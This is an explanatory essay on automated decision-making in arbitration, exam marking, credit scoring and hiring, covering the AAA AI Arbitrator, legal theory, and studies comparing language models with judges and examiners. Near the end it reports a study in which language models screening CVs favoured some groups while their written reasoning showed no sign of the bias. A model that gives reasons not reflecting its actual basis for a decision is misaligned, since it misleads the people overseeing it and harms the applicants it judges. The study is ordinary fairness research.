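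Under FIG's *Technical Regulations 2027* (2026), the Superior Jury makes the final decision on inquiries, and nobody can appeal it, even to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. A national federation pays 300 Swiss francs for its first inquiry at a competition, 500 for the second and 1,000 for each one after that, unless the difficulty score goes up. An inquiry can also lower the score. The jury must follow guidelines for a "Scoring Assistance System" where these apply, but the article on score sheets does not require anyone to record the system's use.

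Morinari Watanabe, the federation's president, wants computers to eventually award scores without judges, and the federation is in talks about using AI-assisted judging at the 2028 Olympics. One obstacle is that the Swiss company Omega has exclusive rights to Olympic timing and scoring until 2032. Watanabe accepts that people would still have to write the rules and deal with exceptional situations, which would presumably include new elements.

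The Jakarta report shows why a simple record of the system's use would help. Women's teams lodged 12 inquiries about difficulty scores in qualification, and three scores changed. Both inquiries on floor led to changes, and the supervisor there had the system available. The supervisor may not have consulted it on those routines, or it may have given the wrong answer. The report counts the inquiries and their outcomes but not the uses of the system, so readers can't tell which.

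## Arbitration and legal questions on which qualified people disagree

Gymnastics officials normally settle the value of a new element before anyone competes with it, but legal disputes are usually decided after the parties have acted. Two companies read a contract differently, each acts on its own reading, and somebody then has to decide who was right, sometimes on a point that nobody has decided before. In arbitration, that person is a private judge whom the parties accept in place of a court.

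On 3 November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, the largest private provider of arbitration, launched an automated judge called the AI Arbitrator. It drafts awards (arbitrators' decisions), and a human arbitrator reviews and signs them.

### From claim to draft award

According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), the AI arbitrator was "trained on" more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined with expert-labelled examples. QuantumBlack, part of the consultancy McKinsey, helped build it. "Trained" may mean several things here, since the announcement also mentions a library of prompts, and the association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* describes models that look up passages in a defined collection of documents.

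In *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, the lawyers Evenchik, Brauer and Martin (2025) asked which awards the American Arbitration Association had used for its AI arbitrator and who had won them. Outsiders can't easily find out, because arbitration is usually confidential.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure. The claimant pays $2,500, and the case goes ahead on the platform only if the other party agrees. If it refuses, the claimant gets a refund, and the dispute goes to the ordinary process if the contract requires the association's arbitration. If the other party agrees, each side uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each round.

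The AI summarises each side's submissions, and the parties can correct the summaries. It then identifies and analyses the key issues, and the human arbitrator comments on the issues and the analysis. Finally, the AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and normally must issue the award within five business days of the parties' deadline for commenting on the summaries.

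The parties can correct a misstatement of their argument, but they never see the analysis or the draft, so they can't correct a bad inference from that argument or tell how much of the award the arbitrator changed. The law firm Travers Smith has suggested that parties would like to know whether the arbitrator confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. Over many cases, this information would also help show how reliable the system is, although a low rate of changes could mean either that the drafts were good or that the reviewers were hurried.

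The published results for the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator measure time and money, not whether its drafts are right. The association's *AI Arbitrator* page gives "early results" of 20–25% faster resolution and savings of at least 35%. But the same figures appear in its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, dated three weeks before the launch, so they can't have come from real cases on the platform. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had still not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it.

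The association has extended the system anyway. In March 2026 it launched the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding simulated decision based only on that party's submissions (American Arbitration Association, 2026). Such a decision may well be too favourable to that party. The AI Arbitrator now also handles commercial disputes. In Canada, ADR Chambers (2026) launched a similar service for small claims in August, in which the AI reaches a decision and a human arbitrator confirms that the reasoning is sound.

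### What the limited scope keeps out

At first the AI Arbitrator took only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, points out that this excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is believable. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* adds that the cases were to be low in value and free of complex factual or legal issues. The association can also remove a case that doesn't suit the platform.

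These limits escalate cases by type, so escalation doesn't depend on the automated judge detecting that a case is beyond its ability. But the firmest limits concern procedure, and a small dispute decided on documents alone can still raise a new legal question.

Suppose a subcontract says that the main contractor must inspect finished work "on site" within five days or lose the right to complain about visible defects. The contractor's engineer inspects the work by live video from a drone, and the subcontractor objects that nobody came to the site. Nobody disputes the facts, the sum is modest and no witness is needed. Yet 1,500 past awards may contain nothing about whether a drone inspection counts as "on site", and whoever screens the case for complexity may not notice the problem until the parties submit their arguments.

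The extension to commercial disputes makes such cases more likely. Awards about late payment for concrete are a poor guide to a dispute over a software licence, so the association would need to add reference data for each new kind of contract.

### Rules with unclear edges

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why no stock of rules or past decisions covers every case. A rule that bans vehicles from a park, for example, clearly covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart thought every general rule has both clear and doubtful cases, because the people who make rules can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever banned vehicles wanted a quiet park but may never have weighed quiet against a child's fun. Making a rule longer changes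 which cases are doubtful, but some doubtful cases always remain.

Under the subcontract, an engineer who walks round the building has inspected it on site, and one who reads a report in the office hasn't. Inspecting it by drone falls somewhere between. Hart thought that existing law doesn't determine the result in such a case, so the judge has discretion, should give good reasons, and makes a little new law by deciding.

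The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed, arguing in *Hard Cases* (1975) and later books that law includes principles as well as rules, and that principles usually give one party a right to win even when no rule settles the case. He often cited Riggs v. Palmer, an 1889 case in which a man who had murdered his grandfather stood to inherit under the will. New York's statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance, relying on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. For Dworkin, the right answer comes from the interpretation that fits past law and shows it in its best moral light. A judge might ask what the inspection clause was for. If it was there to catch defects before the next trade covered them up, and the video showed them clearly, the contractor should win.

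Dworkin's strongest point is that making new law is unfair, because the loser is held liable for breaking a rule that didn't exist at the time. Hart replied, in a postscript published after his death, that in a truly open case neither side had settled law to rely on, so neither can complain of surprise. He seems right about that, but his reply doesn't show that open cases are common. Lawyers' disagreement doesn't show this either, since people also disagree about questions that have answers.

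Hart's and Dworkin's views imply different standards of accuracy for a new case. If Hart is right, a verdict for either side in the drone case could be legally sound. An automated judge would err only by choosing a result outside the range the law permits, reasoning badly, or presenting an open question as settled. If Dworkin is right, one verdict is correct, but there is no list of correct verdicts to compare it with, so we can check the judge only by assessing its argument.

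Predicting what earlier arbitrators would have done is not enough on either view. Arbitrators generally don't have to follow each other's awards, so an automated judge that extends the pattern of 1,500 old awards may give them an authority they never had. Dworkin's judge takes past decisions seriously but can reject some as mistakes.

### Judges and models with the same case

Two experiments compare how judges and language models treat existing law. In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. The judges' decisions varied with how sympathetic the defendant seemed, but precedent had no clear effect.

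Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-4o and found the reverse, with precedent affecting its decisions strongly and sympathy not. Law students in the experiment had also behaved more like GPT-4o than like the judges. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

The experiment split 31 judges across four versions of the case, or about eight per version, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. Researchers can run a model any number of times, but they are still sampling one judge rather than a population of judges.

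In their 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran used GPT-5 to repeat an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. The question was which state's law governed a claim over a car accident. Versions of the case differed in which side the law favoured, which side was more sympathetic, and whether the court had to apply a firm rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 always reached the result the researchers had classed as legally correct, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Neither favoured the more sympathetic side.

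With two possible results, 52% is about what guessing would give. The judges did somewhat better under the rule than under the standard, but that difference could be chance. They worked alone and had less than an hour, without the clerks or research time they would have in court. Under a flexible standard, "correct" depends partly on how the researchers weighed the factors, so GPT-5's perfect score there shows that it weighed them the same way.

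People have drawn opposite lessons from these results. A Washington Post article, reproduced in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, says they show either that judges are fallible or that they are wise. On the first reading, the judges let a defendant's likeability affect a question of law, and the model didn't. On the second, experienced judges sense when strictly applying precedent would be unjust, and a model that can't do this fails to do part of a judge's job. In an April 2026 lecture covered by the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued that models are unlikely to replace human judges soon.

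If the judges in the follow-up departed from the law out of a sense of justice, their departures should follow a pattern, most obviously siding with the more sympathetic party. They didn't do that, so mistakes look like the better explanation. Wisdom is a more plausible explanation in the war crimes appeal, but that experiment had half as many judges. Both experiments supplied the law to be followed, so they tell us little about what a judge that follows precedent faithfully would do in a new case where there is no precedent.

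Sentencing depends less on precedent and more on judgement. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. The study measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, which is a reasonable benchmark but can be a sentence no judge would pass. For example, if half the judges would give two years and half would give six, a model that always gave four would match the average exactly.

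### An answer worth 1, 7 or 8

Something close to this happened in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), in which three qualified examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 Thai bar examination essays. Every examiner and model had the question, the official marking regulation and a reference answer that the examiners had written.

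The answers came from a mock examination taken by 42 students and eight models, and the examiners didn't know that any candidate was a model. The models averaged 13.1 out of 30 and the students 12.0. (The paper says that two of the eight models reached the pass mark of 15, but its table of scores shows three.)

One question concerned when a director's acts bind a company. A candidate reached the right conclusion from the general rule but left out the section that decides the matter, an exception protecting outsiders who act in good faith. The regulation gives 0 or 1 to a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 to one with good reasoning, but doesn't specify which range applies to an answer with this gap. The examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5, and all three noted the missing section.

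The strict examiner's mark makes sense if a conclusion drawn from the wrong provision counts as unreasoned, and the other two marks make sense if the candidate evidently understood the issue. Hart argued that legal rules are unclear at the edges, and the same is true of this marking scheme.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa but works for more than two markers:

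| | Three examiners | Three leading models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 15 answers | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| The ten answers to the other two questions | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The five answers to the company question | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| All answers except the three with the missing section | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The bottom row shows that three answers account for nearly all of the models' large advantage in consistency over the examiners in the top row. The overall figures are also rough because there are so few answers, with 95% intervals of −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and 0.54 to 0.91 for the models.

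None of the 26 models marked the three disputed answers as the strict examiner did. On average, 22 gave marks within a point of the two lenient examiners' range, three gave marks between the lenient and strict ones, and GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict marks but did not give them consistently. Price, size and developer made no obvious difference. Models that had done better as candidates were no closer to the strict reading.

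The three leading models gave marks between those of the strict and lenient examiners, though closer to the lenient ones, so Akarajaradwong and colleagues' conclusion that the models converge on the majority reading is only partly true of these three. Over the three disputed answers, the strict examiner averaged 1.3, the lenient ones 6.7 and 7.2, and the models between 5.8 and 6.0. For the answer above, the models rated the reasoning "acceptable", a category that no examiner chose, and gave marks close to the examiners' average of 5.3. The models marking UK essays also pulled marks to the middle. A compromise is a sensible prediction when you don't know which examiner you will get, but as a verdict it may be worse than either a strict or a lenient mark, because 5.5 is wrong on either reading of the regulation.

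The "majority" was also only two people. If 60% of all Thai examiners were strict on this point, a random panel of three would still have a lenient majority 35% of the time. Markers in Germany also differ widely. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) cites law examination answers, each marked by many people, whose highest and lowest marks were on average 6.47 points apart on a scale from 0 to 18.

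### Choosing a judge when several ratings are defensible

A designer who picks the judge that agrees most often with a panel's majority will probably reject one that marks like the strict examiner, even if the strict reading is legitimate. Removing disputed items, as Krumdick and colleagues did with their finance questions, avoids this problem but leaves the judge untested on such items.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues studied the problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). They note that designers usually collect reference ratings by making each rater choose one option per item, even if two seem reasonable, and then reducing the choices to a single label. That label doesn't show whether a rater thought the other option was wrong or second best. People and models may choose differently between two reasonable options, and the designer will count the difference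 as the judge's error.

Choosing an automated judge by how often it agrees with the majority of raters can favor the worse judge. In an invented example, 60 of 100 answers have only one defensible rating. For the other 40, both "adequate" and "inadequate" are defensible, but most raters pick "adequate" when forced to choose. Judge X gets 10 of the 60 clear answers wrong and rates all 40 unclear ones adequate. Judge Y gets all 60 clear answers right and rates half of the unclear ones inadequate. X agrees with the majority on 90 answers and Y on 80, so a designer who goes by agreement picks X, even though X gave ten indefensible verdicts and Y gave none.

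Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters to mark every option they consider reasonable, then compare those sets with the judge's. In tests on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models, the usual method chose judges that performed, in the worst case, 31% worse than those chosen by the new one. The new method is easy to adopt, since it mostly means changing the question put to the raters.

It suits law less well for two reasons. First, Y treated similar answers differently, which may not matter when filtering chatbot output but is a serious fault in a court, where similar cases should be treated alike. Second, experts may not accept that the other reading is reasonable. The strict Thai examiner might insist that only a 0 or 1 is right. The designer would then have to record what share of examiners accept each mark. For example, two examiners might accept a 7 and one might accept a 1, while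 none accepts a 5.5. This record can't settle whether Hart or Dworkin is right about the answer, but the designer can use it to see which verdicts at least one qualified person would defend.

### Who answers for the award

In its October 2025 answers to common questions, the American Arbitration Association makes the human arbitrator "ultimately responsible" for finding and correcting the AI's mistakes. The association warns in the platform's terms of use, *Digital Dispute Resolution Center™* (2025), that the AI's output may be wrong, outdated or biased and that it doesn't monitor the output in real time.

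Under the rules, however, parties agree that neither the arbitrator nor the association is liable for anything connected with the case, and that they won't call either to testify about it. Human arbitrators have long had similar protection, for the good reason that losing parties would otherwise sue them. Here it also covers an organisation that curated the data for the software that wrote the draft, designed that software and deployed it.

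After signing an award, an arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors, and American courts seldom set aside an award because the arbitrator got the law wrong. The parties' main protection is therefore their consent at the start, which they give before they know whether their dispute will depend on something like the drone.

Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, the arbitrator has real control, including the power to discard the draft. But by the time the arbitrator sees that draft, the AI has summarised the file, listed the issues and proposed a result. The AI also selects the arbitrator from the association's roster, although a party can object on grounds such as bias. The $2,500 fee has to cover the association's costs and the arbitrator's pay, which limits how long anyone can spend on the file. An arbitrator can strike out a bad argument quickly, but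 has to read the contract afresh to notice that the draft treats an open question as settled. A judge built on past awards seems most likely to make that mistake in a new case.

LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025) reports that the arbitrators' edits also feed back into the system, so the reviewers help curate its data. An arbitrator who would have decided the drone case the other way might still sign the draft because it is defensible. If the system treats an unedited draft as approved, later drafts will favor the same reading, which will gradually become the usual one without anybody having chosen it. The association could check for this by paying a second arbitrator to decide a few cases without seeing the draft. If those decisions differed from the signed awards more often than independent arbitrators normally differ from each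 other, the drafts would be influencing the reviewers.

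## Credit scores for people with little recorded history

An arbitrator who receives a draft based on old awards can still read the contract, but a lender handling thousands of card applications a day mostly relies on software to approve or refuse them with the help of credit scores. Lenders have scored borrowers by formula since the late 1950s, and in the United States the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives duties to most of the parties involved. The Act is fairly useful to people whose records contain errors, but much less useful to people with little recorded history.

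### From a lender's records to a score

Most US banks and card companies regularly send the three nationwide credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, data about their customers' accounts, including the balance, the limit and whether the last payment was late. Each bureau uses details such as name, address and Social Security number to match the data to a person, then adds them to that person's file. No federal law requires reporting, and many landlords and phone companies report nothing unless a customer stops paying.

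A formula then turns the file into a score. The main ingredients are the number of accounts, the length of the history, past defaults, how much of the available credit the person is using and the mix of account types. From the files of earlier borrowers, the designer estimates how well each ingredient predicts a serious default, usually a payment at least 90 days late. The score is the predicted odds of repayment on a more convenient scale:

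score = a + b × log(odds of repayment)

For example, a designer might set 600 to mean odds of 10 to 1 and add 40 points each time the odds double. A score of 680 would then mean odds of 40 to 1.

The designer also has to decide how little data is too little. FICO, the best-known US score, requires an account at least six months old and some activity reported in the past six months. The program returns no score for anyone below that minimum, an option that many LLM judges lack. But if a lender refuses everyone without a score, having none is as bad as having a low one. Someone with a single card and seven months of payments gets a three-digit score that looks the same as one based on twenty years of borrowing.

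Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, counted the people without scores for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. These are shares of all US adults:

| | 2010, as first published | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File with a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| File without a score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
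| No file | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

In December 2020, about 7 million adults had no credit file, and about 25 million had one that the scoring model couldn't use. Most of the unscored files had no recent activity, and the rest had too few accounts with enough payment history. Another model might have scored some of these files.

The regulator originally estimated that 25.9 million people had no file, a widely cited figure that was nearly twice the corrected one. Its sample had left out files that contained only deferred student loans, closed accounts or debts in collection, so the regulator counted people with such files as having none. The correction hardly changed the share of adults without a score. But someone whose file shows only an unpaid bill has a different problem from someone with no file, because the only information lenders can see about them is bad.

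### Noise in the file or a fault in the formula

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) asked whether credit scores are less accurate for minority and low-income applicants and, if so, whether the cause is the scoring formula or the data in their credit files. They linked 2009–2017 TransUnion records of 50 million people to marketing and property data. They inferred ethnicity from names and addresses, and classed people in the lowest quarter of estimated incomes as low-income. They tested the VantageScore 3.0 each person had when applying for a mortgage.

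A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage. Leaving rejected applicants out of a test like this would distort the results, because lenders don't reject people at random. Blattner and Nelson therefore looked at whether applicants fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after they applied. Among approved applicants, this was closely related to default on the mortgage itself. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan. Someone with no loans can't default on one, so the study is much more informative about thin files than about empty ones.

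The main measure of accuracy was AUC, the chance that the score ranks a random person who repaid above a random person who defaulted. AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants. These gaps are larger than they sound, because a coin toss would already give an AUC of 0.5. A 7% fall from 0.80, for instance, takes AUC to about 0.74 and removes nearly a fifth of the score's advantage over a coin toss.

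The formula could have caused this in two ways. US law bars lenders from using race in a score, so one formula has to score everybody, even if the same entry means different things for different groups. Minority applicants also make up less than half of the training data, so a formula could fit everyone else better. To test these explanations, Blattner and Nelson built their own scoring models from the files of 364,979 applicants, 23% of them from minorities. The simplest model used 35 variables, and the machine-learning models used 219.

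The researchers trained a separate model for each group to address the first problem, and gave the groups equal weight in training to address the second. Neither change narrowed the gap much. The separate models used similar variables in similar ways, which suggests that a missed payment means roughly the same thing in each group.

Differences in people's files explained more. Among people with one or two accounts, the score put 72% of pairs in the right order, compared with 85% among people with 10 to 14 accounts. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious default on file. The score was also less accurate at predicting what people with a serious default would do next (0.72) than it was for people with a clean file (0.82).

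Blattner and Nelson then sorted applicants into nine groups by past defaults, how thick their credit files were and whether they had a mortgage. If the score had been equally accurate for minority and other applicants within each group, the different mix of files would still have produced an AUC gap of 0.025. The actual gap was 0.054, so the mix accounts for 46% of it. For low-income applicants, the mix accounts for 53% of the gap. Blattner and Nelson acknowledge that these calculations are rough.

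The unexplained half was mostly among people with clean files, whose first default the score was meant to predict. One possible reason is that their incomes are less stable. A nurse and a casual labourer may both have paid every bill for five years, but the labourer is more likely to lose two months' work without warning, and the file does not show that risk.

### Why noise hurts good borrowers

A noisy credit score can harm a good borrower even if such scores aren't too low on average, because a sensible lender gives less weight to an unreliable score and more to what it knows about applicants in general.

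Suppose that creditworthiness averages 600 among applicants, with a standard deviation of 50, and that the lender approves anyone it expects to be above 660. Two applicants score 700. The first has a thick file, and scores from such files are typically off by 25 points. The second has a thin file, with errors 2.2 times as large, which is Blattner and Nelson's estimate of the ratio between minority and other applicants. The best estimate is an average of the score and the general mean, weighted by how precise each is:

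- Thick file: 0.80 × 700 + 0.20 × 600 = 680, so the lender approves.
- Thin file: 0.45 × 700 + 0.55 × 600 = 645, so the lender refuses.

The same arithmetic raises the estimate for a bad borrower with a thin file towards 600, but not far enough for them to get this loan.

Blattner and Nelson use a fuller model of this kind to estimate that equally precise scores would shrink the gaps in mortgage approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders ought to have approved. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including that lenders know how noisy each score is and allow for it.

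A refusal also affects the next score, because someone who can't get a loan can't add loan payments to their credit file. The gap can therefore persist even if nobody discriminates today. The bureau's reference data come from people whom lenders chose to lend to, often based on earlier scores.

### Whether rent and bank records fill the gap

If the formula isn't the main problem, the obvious remedy is more data. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) lists the people most likely to benefit from "alternative data", which usually means records such as rent payments and bank transactions. They include all the adults without scores and about 100 million with low or middling ones. The list doesn't show how much more accurate their scores would be with the new data.

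Blattner and Nelson tested one extra source, payday-loan records from a specialist bureau, but adding these to their models did not narrow the gap. They cite earlier research which found that the average payday-loan applicant was already behind on more than half of the balances reported to an ordinary bureau, so the new records may largely have repeated what lenders could already see.

Rent and bank records may do better, because they can contain favorable information that the credit bureaus never receive. Bank transactions also show how steady someone's income is, which may be what the score misses about people with clean files. But more data will also reveal bad risks, and some people would be refused credit because of it. Rent records are also less informative if landlords report only punctual tenants, because a tenant with no rent on file may have paid late or may just have a landlord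 who doesn't report.

A convincing test of whether rent and bank data predict repayment would need to include people who currently can't borrow. A lender could offer small loans to a random sample of applicants without scores, record predictions based on their rent and bank data, and compare these with repayment after a year or two. It would lose money on some of the loans, but it would learn how people repay when they haven't been selected by score, which it can't learn from existing files.

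### What US law requires of each party

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, anyone who sends data to a credit bureau is a furnisher. A furnisher must not report information that it knows or has reasonable cause to believe is wrong, and must correct its mistakes. If the bureau forwards a customer's dispute, the furnisher must investigate. Customers can sue a furnisher that fails to investigate a forwarded dispute, but only regulators can enforce the general duty to report accurately.

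The bureau, the main data curator here, must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". It may supply a report only for purposes the Act permits, and must leave out most negative information after seven years. When someone disputes an entry, the bureau normally has 30 days to check it, and must correct or delete whatever it can't verify.

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses an application because of a credit report must tell the applicant. The notice must name the bureau and give the score, if the lender used one, with the main factors that lowered it. It must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and can't explain it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the file, dispute its contents and, if the dispute fails, add a short statement. For many of these rules, people can claim damages from companies that break them. Some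 job applicants have sued to have the Act applied to hiring scores.

The Act regulates the designer of the formula much less. It regulates the accuracy of the entries but sets no minimum for how well a score must predict or how much data it must use.

This process works reasonably well for a tenant with a false late payment on file. The refusal notice directs the tenant to the bureau, the file contains the false entry, and the lender that reported it has to check it. But a nurse who moved from Manila three years ago, has paid rent and phone bills on time since then, and uses a debit card might be refused for having too little credit history. That reason is accurate, and because the nurse's file is empty, it contains no errors to dispute.

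The nurse can't use the dispute procedure, because it covers the accuracy and completeness of items in the file, not the completeness of the file as a whole. The bureau has no duty to look for rent payments, and the landlord has no duty to report them. However, bureaus sometimes fail to match part of a person's history to the main file, leaving what Kambara and Luce call a fragment file. In that case the missing record exists, and a complaint may lead the bureau to merge the two files.

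US equal credit opportunity rules also let applicants ask a lender to consider evidence that their credit history misrepresents them. The nurse could try this with rent receipts, although it is less clear how the rule applies to someone with no credit history. Even if this worked, the nurse would have to ask each lender separately, and the nurse's credit file would stay empty until one agreed to lend.

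### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

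It was unclear how this applied when one company produced the score and another refused the loan. A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a private credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

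Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the case gave the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) its first chance to interpret Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the court applied three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a term the court read broadly enough to include a calculated probability of repayment. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which nobody disputed. Third, it must affect the person significantly, and the court held that it did because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

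The court wanted to close a gap between the two companies. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not owe the applicant an explanation. The lender might have to explain but generally couldn't, because it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score. The notice that US lenders must send states that the bureau did not make the decision. It leaves much of this gap open, although it does tell the applicant the main factors.

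Under the judgment, a bureau's duties depend partly on how its customers use its scores. If a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the score itself counts as a decision. The same score may not count as one at a bank that treats it as one factor among several and has staff review borderline cases. The court didn't say how heavily a bank must rely on a score for it to count as a decision, and the bureau may not know how each bank uses its scores. A lender could also add a hurried human check to make its reliance look weaker than it is.

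The judgment also might not make scores more accurate for people with thin files. A national law that authorises automated scoring must require appropriate statistical methods and measures to minimise errors. Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that a bureau could comply fully and still produce much noisier scores for some people than for others, because the extra noise comes from missing data rather than a fault in the method.

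### Refused a contract for ten euros a month

A second case concerned what the explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so it alone could not explain the refusal. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment, and the court enforcing the ruling asked what information would be enough.

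According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's summary of the judgment, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, since few people could understand it. It may be appropriate to show how different data would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see. A national law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

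Telling applicants with thin files what would have changed the decision could help them more than the US notice does. "You would have passed with one more account, open for a year" is much easier to act on than "Too little credit history", and it would also show a regulator how heavily the formula penalises missing data. But the applicant may have no way to open that account, and could then be blamed for not doing so, as Lima and colleagues warn.

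The GDPR also gives people the right to have incomplete data completed, while US law gives no such right for a whole file. The nurse from Manila might argue in Vienna that her three years of rent payments belong in the record. A bureau might not have to add them, because it could reply that it never set out to collect rent data and that its file is complete for its own purpose.

The wording of Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision in a package to simplify digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says the change would turn a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, a company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that governments in the Council of the EU appeared to have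 dropped the change. The list of GDPR amendments in the Council's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), doesn't include it.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until a new law passes, Article 22 and both judgments still apply, as does the EU's AI Act, which classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Even under the Commission's version, a bureau whose scores settle loan applications would probably still count as making automated decisions, because that version would mainly change when such decisions are allowed.

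## Hiring software and the division of duties between vendor and employer

A borrower who is refused a loan in the United States gets a notice with the main reasons, but a rejected job applicant usually gets a short email and may never learn that software scored the application. Two US lawsuits are testing whether the software vendor owes such an applicant anything. The EU has set duties for vendors and employers but postponed most of them until December 2027.

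### Three ways to score an applicant

The simplest method compares the CV with the job posting. The software extracts skills and job titles from both and measures the overlap, often after converting words to numbers so that "bookkeeper" and "accounts assistant" count as similar. If a posting for a warehouse manager lists ten skills and the program finds seven in the CV, the score might be 70%. An army quartermaster may have all ten but describe them in terms the program doesn't match to the posting.

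Other software learns from past hiring. The designer collects earlier applications, notes which led to an interview or a job, and fits a formula that predicts the same outcome for new applicants. The reference data are recruiters' decisions, which may be poor evidence of who did the job well. Anthony May, a lawyer quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, gives the example of a company whose executives all went to Ivy League colleges and played lacrosse, traits the software will associate with success.

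An employer can also have an LLM judge read the CV and score it against a prompt. This doesn't require data on past hires, and the model may well interpret a job title like "quartermaster" correctly. But the prompt rarely covers every kind of career, and for careers it leaves out, the score depends on what the model learned in training.

All of these systems have few records comparable to those of people with unusual careers. Disabled applicants are particularly hard to learn about, because disabilities differ so much and many applicants don't mention them. An application may show only an indirect effect of a disability, such as an employment gap, part-time work or a late degree.

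Suppose a vendor has 20,000 past applications, 60 of which show a career gap of more than eight years, and three of those 60 applicants got the job. Their hiring rate is 5%, but with so few cases the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. The hiring rate also measures how recruiters treated these applicants, and nobody knows how the other 57 would have done the job. The vendor has little reason to notice the problem, because a formula that misjudged all 60 would lose only 0.3 percentage points of overall accuracy.

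### Tests of language models as recruiters

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview applicants whose CVs differed in signs of race and sex. Earlier tests had suggested that a simple instruction against bias was enough to prevent it. Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female applicants, and the models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias.

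Dividing duties between vendor and employer is a problem because the vendor tests the model, but the employer often supplies the details in the prompt. A vendor could honestly report that its tool had passed a bias test, but the tool could still fail with the employer's own prompt.

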